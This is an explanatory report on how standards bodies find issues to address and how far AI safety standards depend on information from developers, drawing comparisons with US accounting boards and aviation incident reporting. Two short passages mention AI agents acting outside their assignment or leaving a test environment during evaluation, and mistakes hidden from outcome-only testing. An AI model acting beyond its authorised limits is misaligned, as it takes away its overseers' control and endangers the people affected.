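# How AI safety standards bodies find the issues they need to address, and their reliance on information from developers

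## What standards bodies do and why they must find issues first

A standard is a documented set of requirements or methods that organisations can follow and be checked against. Standards specify the size of a screw thread, how a company reports its profits, and how the maker of a medical device manages risk. A standards body is any organisation, public or private, that writes and updates standards. In artificial intelligence (AI), these bodies spent their first years mostly on shared vocabulary and general management. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, noted that they had paid little attention to the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. That has begun to change, and frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train these models, would have to follow the new standards.

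Some standards take far more inside knowledge to write than others. Fort sorts them into standards for terminology, for processes and management, for measurement, for product testing and performance, and for interfaces between systems. A committee can agree on a definition of "neural network" without seeing anyone's test results. But to decide how well a model must perform at, for example, breaking into computer networks before its developer has to take extra precautions to protect the public, the committee needs to know how models perform and what has gone wrong so far.

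### Five steps from a problem to a checked requirement

Issue identification is the step at which a standards body learns of a problem. The body then makes an agenda decision, formally choosing to start, defer or refuse work on it. During drafting, experts write requirements to address the problem. Adoption usually involves a vote after a period of public comment. The final step is compliance checking, in which a company's own staff, an auditor or a regulator compares the company's practices with the requirements. Many standards bodies leave this step to others.

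The first AI standard to gain legal effect under the European Union's AI Act shows how long the process can take. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. The issue came from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which in May 2023 asked the two European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act. They accepted, with an original deadline of April 2025 that was later moved to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline. A joint committee wrote the draft, which went out for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National members could vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, including a trade union confederation, could comment, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert dates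 adoption to 12 July 2026 and legal effect to 14 October. Most of the compliance checking is still to come, because the duties on high-risk AI systems that the standard supports start to apply only in December 2027. Lawmakers postponed those duties partly because the standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

That is almost three and a half years from request to legal effect. A problem discovered halfway through was already hard to get into the standard, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an emergency measure that made it harder. If the enquiry on an AI standard goes well, they skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. So a standard could be published with a real gap that a union or consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry.

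A problem that nobody has brought to a standards body is less likely to be addressed than a documented gap, because drafting, adoption and checking all take the list of issues as given. Incident-response guidance, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, developed around conventional software and attacks on it. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, can do damage without an attacker by acting outside its assignment. A company could follow well-drafted guidance exactly, pass its audit, and still have no procedure for responding when its own agent leaves a test environment. Even a careful auditor would miss the omission, because the auditor checks against the text.

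NIST's report on a workshop it held, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST started by identifying the gaps, with help from more than 400 participants. It now plans new guidance, including a document on agents that take unintended actions outside their task during training and evaluation. For AI, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

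### Who staffs, funds and oversees the bodies

The issues a standards body hears about depend a good deal on who works there and who funds it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, is a private non-profit with full-time members and its own professional staff. Public companies fund it through a fee under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, treats the board's standards as authoritative and oversees its budget. When deciding whether to recognise a board in this way, the SEC must consider, among other things, the "need to keep standards current" as business changes. A board that stopped finding new issues would therefore fail to do something the law expects of it.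 Auditors, rather than the FASB, check companies' accounts, and a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors.

Most technical standards come instead from consensus committees of volunteer experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run the main one for AI. Countries send delegations with equal votes, and the experts' employers generally pay for their time. Fort writes that ISO and IEC earn money by selling the finished standards, most of which are behind a paywall. No regulator oversees the committee, although a government can decline to use its standards. The committee draws on a lot of expertise, but many of the experts work for companies with a stake in the result, and Fort names industry capture as a risk to the legitimacy of the process.

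Europe's version of this arrangement has drawn complaints. In January 2025, a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee, according to a case document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission, which commissions the standards but does not write them, for more openness in the process.

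A government agency is staffed by civil servants and publicly funded, so it relies less on industry, but it answers to elected officials. NIST's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in La Nación. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

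Agencies also differ in what they can find out for themselves. The same report describes how the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. By contrast, NIST's centre tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

An industry self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Its member firms pay for it, its employees examine them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the three developers are exploring something similar for themselves, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's planned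 name. The comparison with FINRA is imperfect because no US agency supervises frontier developers as the SEC supervises FINRA. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The bodies now at work on AI safety standards are mostly committees and agencies:

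- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee, has published standards on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee, writes the standards that support the AI Act; Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published and 35 under development.
- NIST writes voluntary guidelines, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models for national security risks and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
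- INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, is drafting a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI.
- The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, independent experts whom the Commission appointed, wrote a voluntary text that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties on such models.

Only INCITS and the Code's drafters focus mainly on frontier models. INCITS has opened its project to industry, government, academia and civil society, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The announcement quotes two supporters, one of whom heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers.

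### Standards, laws and company frameworks

Laws come from a legislature or an authority it empowers, bind everyone within their scope, and carry penalties, whereas a standard normally binds nobody by itself. Laws tend to state duties broadly ("have a quality management system"), and standards supply the detail.

Frontier developers have meanwhile written rules for themselves. In a safety framework, a company names the severe risks it will test for, sets capability thresholds (levels of performance at which a model needs stronger safeguards) and commits to certain steps when a model reaches one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. The frameworks were more concrete and easier to update, but they often left out basic matters, such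 as what the company meant by risk, why it set a threshold where it did, or what a test result implied about the likelihood of harm. Each company also decided how much to disclose. Decades of use in other industries had made the standards systematic, but they were abstract and had not been written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

The comparison also found that some of the company frameworks set up channels for reporting serious incidents. Neither the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, nor ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI, explicitly addresses incident reporting. A standards committee that wanted to close this gap would have to learn from the developers, who can rewrite their own frameworks. It would also have to judge whether their practice was any good, which is harder to do from the outside.

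A law can make a voluntary standard binding. The most direct way is to put the requirements into legislation, backed by a regulator and fines. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would do this for frontier AI companies through its Australian AI Standards, though no draft legislation exists yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). American accounting relies on recognition instead. The SEC accepts the FASB's standards as the ones that public companies must use.

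The EU uses a gentler method, the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. Once they publish one for the AI Act, the Commission reviews it against the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the standard accurately reflects the Act, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. EN 18286 now carries this presumption for Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company may still prove its compliance another way, but it then has to build the case itself, so most will presumably follow the standard.

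A missed issue has more serious consequences when a standard has legal backing. If a problem never reached the committee, a company can gain the presumption of conformity without having dealt with it. The Commission's review is not designed to find such omissions either, because it checks the standard against the Act, not against the problems occurring inside AI companies.

### What a standards body can know

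Established standards bodies learn about problems in several ways. Outsiders submit agenda requests, which ask the body to take up an issue. People who apply a standard send practitioner inquiries, which may reveal a gap or an ambiguity. Employees do staff monitoring, regularly searching practice, research, filings and news for new problems. In industries where mistakes kill people, bodies also learn from incident reports, inspections and audits. All of these depend on somebody noticing the problem and being free to report it.

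In frontier AI, the person who first notices a problem usually works for the developer. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the outcome sees a correct booking and misses a serious mistake the agent made along the way, which appears only in the full record of its steps. For a model still in training or internal testing, that record is stored on the developer's computers. Outside evaluators can ask to see more, but the Associated Press notes that large developers can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

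AI developers know relevant facts that standards bodies do not, which economists call an information asymmetry. This need not involve concealment, since a developer may not have looked for an issue, or may not have recognised it as a matter for a standard. But a standards body that depends on the developer's word cannot easily tell those cases apart from one in which the developer kept quiet. To do so, it needs an independent channel, meaning a source of information that still works if the developer chooses not to disclose. The worth of any AI safety standard therefore depends on what the standards body can know when the firms it would bind hold most of the evidence.

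## Requests, inquiries and staff monitoring in accounting standards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has set US accounting standards for companies and non-profit organisations since 1973, and it has published detailed rules on how outsiders can bring it a problem. A smaller body, the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), sets standards for the federal government's accounts. Both sets of standards are part of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that American accounts have to follow. Most of the people who deal with these boards are preparers, who draw up an organisation's accounts; auditors, who check them; and investors, who use them.

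### Requests and questions from outside

Under FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), any person or organisation could send the board an agenda request, a letter asking it to re-examine any part of the Accounting Standards Codification, the single text that contains its standards. The letter was supposed to name the passage, explain what was wrong with it and propose a solution, which is much easier for someone who already knows the standards well. The board then considered whether it had already dealt with the argument when it wrote the standard, and whether later events called for another look. In its *Agenda Consultation* (2025), an invitation to comment on its future work, the board encouraged people to keep sending requests as problems arise.

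Banks recently had some success in asking the FASB to change its rules on hedge accounting. Fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and a bank that owns them can offset the loss with a derivative, a contract that gains value as the bonds lose it. Hedge accounting lets the bank record both effects in the same period, which keeps its reported profits steadier. US standards did not allow this for the interest-rate risk on held-to-maturity securities, the bonds that a bank has said it will keep until the borrower repays. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, critics complained that the wording discouraged banks from managing this risk, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FASB to consider hedge accounting in HTM securities* (2026). The American Bankers Association (ABA) and others asked for changes, and on 25 February 2026 the FASB approved projects to make them.

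The board published a draft with three amendments on 17 June. ABA Banking Journal's *FASB proposes targeted improvements to hedge accounting guidance* (2026) reports that the board credited the ABA and other stakeholders with identifying all three issues, though the association owns the journal and has an interest in stressing its own influence. Although the bank's collapse was front-page news, nearly three years passed before the agenda decision. The draft then took less than four months.

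The FASB learns of smaller problems from the questions practitioners send to its technical inquiry service. A single question may only mean that an accountant missed a paragraph, but if several firms ask about the same paragraph, its wording is probably at fault. In its report on an earlier consultation, the FASB (2022) noted suggestions for a public and more transparent process for handling these inquiries. A private answer helps one company, and outsiders cannot tell which questions keep coming up.

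FASAB has a similar service for federal accounts. According to its *Technical Inquiries*, preparers, auditors, consultants and individuals can submit questions. On the form, FASAB asks inquirers for their own preliminary answer, the standards they considered, the views of others involved, and whether an auditor has already raised the matter as a finding. If a government department and its auditor have read the same paragraph in opposite ways, that gives the staff better evidence of ambiguity than one accountant's confusion would.

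A staff member replies within about a week to start the process, and a full answer can take three or four weeks. The answer gives only the staff's opinion. If the staff find that an issue needs the board's attention, they recommend that the board deliberate on it, and the board can then amend the standard or issue guidance.

### What the staff look for themselves

Staff at accounting standards bodies mostly monitor for what accountants call diversity in practice, in which companies account for the same kind of transaction in different ways. Much of it is visible in published accounts, so the staff can notice it even if nobody complains. Reducing unacceptable diversity is one of the FASB's stated reasons for changing a standard. The staff also monitor issues that the board has decided not to pursue. In June 2022, for example, the board dropped a project on how companies account for changes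 to a lease, and told the staff to keep monitoring how companies applied the existing guidance.

Staff also have to seek out investors, who use the accounts but seldom contact the board themselves. *FASB Releases 2025 Investor Outreach Report* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that the FASB's staff had more than 400 interactions with investors in the year to June 2025, and that the board initiated nearly all of them. This is probably because requesting a change takes more effort than it is worth to any one investor. A bank with a derivatives problem employs people who work on accounting standards all day, and it gains directly from a change. A clearer note on taxes helps thousands of investors a little, so few of them would write a letter to get it.

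Advisory councils are a more regular source of advice. The main one is the Financial Accounting Standards Advisory Council. The trustees of the FASB's parent foundation appoint its members, at least 20 people from a range of occupations. Under the FASB rules of 2011, the council advises on priorities and on "matters likely to require the attention of the FASB". Other groups represent investors, private companies, non-profits and small businesses. Under the rules, one purpose of such groups is to give early warning of problems in implementing standards.

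Deloitte's *FASB Posts FASAC Meeting Recap* (2026) reports that the council discussed investment in data centres, the use of AI and the growth of private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) at its March 2026 meeting. The next quarter, the FASB added a project on investment companies' disclosures about private credit. It is unclear how much the council influenced this decision. Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026) links the new topics to investors' requests for more transparency, so the council may only have confirmed what the board was hearing elsewhere.

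The board also conducts post-implementation reviews of some of its major standards, which examine whether a standard gives investors useful information at a reasonable cost after it comes out. In 2022 the board was reviewing its standards on leases, credit losses and revenue, and it released its report on leases in late 2025, according to Crowe's *Q4 2025 Accounting and Financial Reporting Developments*. These reviews can find problems that appear only when thousands of companies try to follow a standard. They are less suited to finding new issues, because they start from standards that already exist.

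### The agenda consultations

Every few years the FASB holds a broad consultation on which topics it should address. Its staff first collect suggestions in meetings with investors, preparers, auditors and academics. They then publish the suggestions in an invitation to comment, where they ask people to rank the topics and add any that are missing. The board has done this twice under its current chair, Richard Jones. FASB's *Agenda Consultation* (2025), a set of staff slides from October 2025, gives the number of responses to the latest round.

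| | 2021 consultation | 2025 consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders met beforehand | More than 200, over 70 of them investors | More than 200 |
| Invitation published | 24 June 2021 | 3 January 2025 |
| Comments due | 22 September 2021 | 30 June 2025 |
| Topics | More than 40 raised in the early meetings | 42 in the invitation, over 70 for staff analysis afterwards |
| Responses | 522, of which 445 dealt only with digital assets | 129 |

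The response totals are not quite comparable, because the 2025 figure includes views from meetings as well as letters. Without the 445 letters on digital assets, the 2021 consultation had 77 responses. Investors sent 29% of these, preparers 21%, auditors and other practitioners 19% and trade groups 14%. The FASB reports that investor responses had more than quadrupled since a similar exercise in 2016, and that all seven of the investors' top priorities ended up on one of its agendas.

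The board is less likely to take up topics that are raised late. In 2021 respondents suggested seven subjects that the invitation had left out. Each had only a few supporters, and in May 2022 the board declined to start a project on any of them. The list in the invitation therefore has a large influence on which projects the board starts, and it depends on whom the staff happened to meet.

In 2025 the responses were more scattered, but the staff told the board that three topics stood out: hedge accounting, alternative funding arrangements, and how the rules on combining companies' accounts interact with other transactions. Jones promised that every issue would return for a public vote, according to CFO Dive.

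### From an issue to a project

The FASB has a research agenda and a technical agenda. The chair alone decides what goes on the research agenda, where staff gather information and look for possible solutions. Only projects on the technical agenda can lead to a standard, and a majority of the board has to approve them.

Before 2013 the chair controlled both. Under the 2011 rules, the chair had to consult other members and the staff before adding a project, but did not need their votes. According to Accounting Today's *FASB and GASB Become More Democratic*, the trustees ended this "leadership agenda process" in 2013 at the suggestion of the FASB's chair and her counterpart at the board for state and local government accounts. Since then the boards have made these decisions by majority vote in public meetings, though they do not vote on issues that never reach a meeting. According to Tysiac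 (2013), *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB*, the foundation's president argued that the change would give the public more insight into the reasons for the decisions.

An issue must meet three criteria to join the technical agenda. There must be an "identifiable and sufficiently pervasive" need to improve the standards. There must be a workable solution whose benefits are likely to justify its costs. And the board must be able to define the scope of the problem. Deciding whether an issue meets these criteria takes judgment.

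The FASB turns down many topics. In April 2026 it declined to change its definitions of public and nonpublic entities but added a narrow project on hedging liabilities, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds April 22 Meeting*. In June it decided not to start projects on earnings per share or on any of the non-profit issues before it, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 11 Meeting* (2026).

The pervasiveness test makes sense in accounting, where a confusing rule usually does more damage when more companies have to apply it. But it delays work on anything new, since a transaction that only two companies have tried is not pervasive. That delay is tolerable if the likely result is a few odd balance sheets. The test would be a poor one for AI safety, where a single rare event could do most of the harm.

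### The Emerging Issues Task Force

The full process is too slow for some problems. In 1984 the FASB formed the Emerging Issues Task Force (EITF) to settle narrow questions answerable under existing standards, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*. The board chose members whose jobs made them aware of new issues early. As of 2012, a position became the group's consensus if no more than three members objected, and it then needed the FASB's ratification. The SEC could speak at the meetings and tell the agenda committee if it thought a question had only one acceptable answer.

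For a time the task force chose its own issues, sometimes 30 or 40 a year, and its decisions took effect right after its meetings. Over the years the FASB absorbed this work into its full process, and by 2023 the task force could address only projects that the board had put on its agenda (Lugo, 2023, *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year to Leverage Emerging Issues Task Force*). This was an odd use of people the board had picked because they knew about problems early.

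Some respondents to the 2021 consultation wanted the task force to work more like its international counterpart, which sets its own agenda in response to questions about how to apply a standard. Lugo reported that Jones announced a compromise in December 2023. The task force regained control of its agenda and can accept requests directly from outsiders, but when it reaches a consensus, it can only send the FASB an agenda request that suggests an answer. It needs a majority of its members to send a recommendation to the board.

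The Accountant lists the 11 members of the reconstituted group:

- five are chief accountants of audit firms (PwC, EY, KPMG, Deloitte and Crowe);
- three come from companies that prepare accounts (ServiceNow, Citigroup and American Electric Power);
- three come from firms that analyse accounts (Moody's, R.G. Associates and Schilit Forensics).

*FASB Appoints New Member to its Emerging Issues Task Force* (O'Bannon, 2025) reports that Jones appointed Angie Storm, by then KPMG's chief accountant, to the task force in August 2025. Having many auditors on the task force helps it find issues, because a large firm may meet the same question at dozens of clients. But those clients pay the firms' fees, so an auditor may be slower to raise a practice that suits them.

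The new arrangement has produced results, though slowly. The group's first two recommendations became FASB projects. One was about how to identify the acquirer in certain takeovers. The FASB published a draft in October 2024 and a final standard in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *FASB Q2 2025* (2025). The other was about companies that exchange old debt for new. The FASB took comments on a draft until May 2025 and was still finalising the standard in mid-2026.

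### The federal board's duty to answer

The FASAB commits more firmly to answering people who write in. Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2026), updated in April, any individual or organisation may ask in writing for the board to address a new issue or re-examine an existing standard. The board will respond and explain how it dealt with the request. The explanation helps even people whose requests fail, because they learn whether the board found the problem too small, already covered or less urgent than others, and can come back with better evidence. Under the FASB's 2011 rules, the chair similarly described the decision on each agenda request in a quarterly report.

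The federal board also tries to study issues before it commits to them. Its executive director starts the agenda decision before staff are free to take on new work, which leaves time for pre-agenda research. The director asks outside people and organisations for suggestions, and may publish short descriptions of potential projects for comment. The chair can also call a public hearing on the potential projects. Members then vote on projects by oral poll at a meeting, where a project needs at least a majority, compared with two-thirds for a final standard.

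The board also invites comments on its three-year plan every year. After the latest round, the staff reported general support and recommended no change to the agenda, according to FASAB's *FY 25 Annual Report Comment Review* (2026).

The FASAB is closer to the organisations it writes rules for than the FASB is. Its three sponsors are the Treasury Secretary, the director of the White House budget office and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency. The Treasury and the budget office are part of the government whose accounts the standards cover. But the accountants' professional body, which recognises the FASAB's standards as GAAP, expects the board to be free of "undue influence" from its constituency. A federal law on advisory committees also gives the public access to the board's meetings and records.

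### Crypto assets, from request to standard

The question of how to account for crypto assets went through most of the FASB's process. US standards had no specific rules for bitcoin, so companies generally treated it as an intangible asset, like a trademark. They had to write it down when its price fell but could not write it back up when the price recovered. If a company bought a bitcoin for $10,000 and the price fell to $6,000, then rose to $15,000, its accounts would still show $6,000. The board had turned down earlier requests for a project on crypto, most recently in late 2020, when few companies held it.

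Jones announced the agenda consultation in December 2020, and the June 2021 invitation to comment included digital assets as one of several emerging areas. Holders of digital assets, investors, academics, preparers and others sent 445 letters that were only about digital assets. They all asked for fair value, which in practice means the current market price. The FASB found that respondents of every type wanted a project on digital assets.

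The rest went fairly quickly:

- On 15 December 2021, Jones added digital assets to the research agenda, together with commodities that trade on exchanges.
- On 11 May 2022, the board heard the results of the research and voted to add a project on certain digital assets to the technical agenda. It declined to do the same for commodities.
- In March 2023 it published a draft standard.
- In December 2023 it issued the final one, which requires companies to measure the crypto assets it covers at fair value and to include gains and losses in their profits.
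- The standard took effect for financial years starting after 15 December 2024.

The standard took three years from the start of the consultation, including 17 months before the board agreed to write it. Separating crypto from commodities probably helped by narrowing the board's problem.

The standard left some problems unresolved, and about 31 respondents raised crypto assets again in the 2025 consultation. They disagreed on how urgent the matter was, but many described problems that led companies to account for crypto assets differently. A few wanted the standard to cover crypto assets that a company had created and later bought back, according to CFO Dive. Others asked the board to let companies classify some stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price, as cash equivalents. By the end of 2025, the FASB had added projects on cash equivalents and on transfers of crypto assets, according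 to Crowe.

### Whose problems reach the agenda

Academic critics have long doubted that such procedures simply find the most important problems. Fogarty, Hussein and Ketz, in *Political Aspects of Financial Accounting Standard Setting in the USA* (1994), treated standard setting as a contest in which the power of the board's constituents matters. On this view, what reaches the agenda depends on who can press a claim as well as how serious the claim is. Joni Young, in *Outlining Regulatory Space* (1994), studied how issues came onto the FASB's agenda and argued that people construct accounting problems rather than discover them. They do this by persuading others that a practice is a problem and that the FASB is the right body to deal with it.

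Some of the recent history fits this account. The banks had a trade association that could turn a complaint into specific amendments. The crypto letters already proposed a solution, and many of their writers stood to benefit if companies could report gains on bitcoin. The FASB also takes some of its technical staff from accounting firms and industry, usually for two years, with the expectation that they will return to their employers. They bring current knowledge of practice, but they also have a reason not to annoy those employers.

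The boards reply that an open process and independent members limit this kind of influence. The FASB's members serve full time, and its rules restrict their investments, financial ties to former employers and arrangements for future jobs. Comment letters are public, and the board votes on its agenda in public. When the SEC (2003) assessed whether the FASB met the legal requirements for recognition, it examined the organisation's structure and procedures as well as its standards.

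The board sometimes acts against the wishes of the companies that follow its standards. In the 2021 consultation, investors wanted companies to break down their expenses in more detail, while other respondents warned about cost and complexity. The board issued a standard anyway. It also dropped a long-running project on goodwill, the premium a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. About a fifth of the broader group of respondents had wanted it to finish that project, but no investor had called it a top priority. These decisions suggest that these companies do not control the agenda.

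The critics have a stronger case about problems that nobody raises. Outsiders can use public votes and letters to check how the board treated the requests it received, but they cannot see the requests that people lacked the time, money or knowledge to write. The FASB tries to fill this gap by holding hundreds of meetings with investors, but it still chooses whom to meet.

### Evidence that does not depend on the company

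A major advantage for the FASB is that it rarely has to rely on companies' willingness to report problems. Public companies must publish accounts, with notes explaining their methods. In the crypto case, anyone could compare the price of bitcoin with the figure on a company's balance sheet and see that the rules produced a strange result, so an analyst could have written the agenda request without ever speaking to the company.

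Auditors read companies' contracts and internal records as well as their published accounts, and a large audit firm does so at many companies at once. Its chief accountant may hear about a new kind of loan from several audit teams before any of the borrowers has published accounts that include it. The firm cannot name the borrowers because of client confidentiality, but it can describe the loan to the EITF and ask how to account for it. Audits of AI developers are too new and too limited to give standards bodies a similar view across companies.

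The SEC also monitors company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and its staff can ask a company to justify or correct an accounting method. If staff keep seeing the same difficulty, they can raise it with the FASB or at a meeting of the task force. A company that would prefer to avoid attention must still file its accounts and have them audited. Major accounting frauds have shown that a company can sometimes deceive both its auditor and the SEC, but doing so is illegal, whereas an AI developer can often legally withhold a test result.

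## Incident reports in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine learn of many incidents only because somebody reports them. A flight that nearly hits a mountain and then lands normally, for example, leaves no public trace, unlike an unusual accounting method, which appears in a company's published accounts. The person reporting an incident often made the mistake or works for the company that did, so these fields have had to find ways to get people to report against their own interest.

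### The near miss behind aviation's reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. They narrowly missed a mountaintop and landed safely. The airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. As NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place six weeks later, on 1 December, and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

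The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules for airlines. After the crash, it recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can make such rules, set up an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA started its own programme in spring 1975, with little result. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), Eisenbraun attributes this partly to distrust. Pilots and others had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions, and believed that it had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA was now asking them to report their own mistakes, and could punish them for what they reported.

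The FAA then turned to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which had no power to discipline pilots. NASA would receive and analyse the reports, and the FAA promised people who filed reports anonymity and immunity from discipline, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. Organisations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the system to their members. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and by 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

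Under the original terms, one report gave everyone involved in an incident immunity. In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end this. He said the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He also thought the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS found.

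Pilots and controllers objected strongly, and a congressional subcommittee held hearings. Its chairman, John Burton, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. Another study found that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. The system's defenders worried about losing some of the other 97%, since a pilot who was unsure whether he had broken a rule might not file a report.

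The compromise that followed gave immunity only to the person who filed the report, who could use it once and had to prove that the report was on time. The FAA could still investigate and record a violation. In return, the ban on using the reports for discipline became a binding rule in the Federal Aviation Regulations, about five years after the near miss at Dulles.

Reports have also contributed to rules about flying. The "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981 bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA, which runs ASRS, says the programme had considerable input into the rule, but does not separate the influence of the reports from that of accident investigations.

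### What happens to a pilot's report

Anyone can file a report with ASRS, including mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. Pilots sent about seven in ten of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. The current terms of protection are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not fine a reporter or suspend a licence if all of these are true:

- the violation was inadvertent;
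- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources, such as a controller who saw the same event.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the programme up to the end of 2023. They may telephone the reporter to clear something up. They combine reports about the same event, and use a common set of categories to code the reports they select for full analysis. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA returns this strip as a receipt and doesn't keep a copy. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents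 to the authorities with the names still on them. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but cannot order them to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" that marks pavement aircraft should not use, and to move it closer to the runway. After another, an FAA office found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and scheduled a correction. According to Billings, the NASA scientist who managed the system, NASA sent 130 alerts in its first quarter and received 108 responses, and action was under way on 70 of them.

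### Recommendations that the regulator must answer

Under Title 49 of the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary can adopt all or part of the recommendation or refuse it, but must give a timetable for adoption or reasons for refusal. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the response in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on refusals and missed deadlines for airline safety recommendations.

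The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) tightened its internal procedures in July, replacing an order from 1994. Urgent recommendations now need a response within 30 days. The FAA and the department's other agencies must meet with the NTSB at least once a quarter. They must also tell the department's leaders when a disagreement reaches an impasse, including one over the cost of a new rule.

The regulator still doesn't have to agree with a recommendation, and the NTSB can only grade its reply. *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the department's hazardous materials agency (PHMSA), lists grades such as "Open Unacceptable Response". The NTSB issued 131 new recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

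The NTSB can also make its case to Congress. It has recommended that aircraft in busy airspace carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives position signals from other aircraft nearby. The NTSB's *Analysis of ALERT Act* compared two bills and concluded that one would require the equipment everywhere the NTSB wanted it and the other would not. Legislators could therefore see where a bill departed from the investigators' advice. The FASAB's duty to explain its decisions to people who send it letters works similarly, but an accident investigator has far more evidence for its requests than most letter writers do.

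### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

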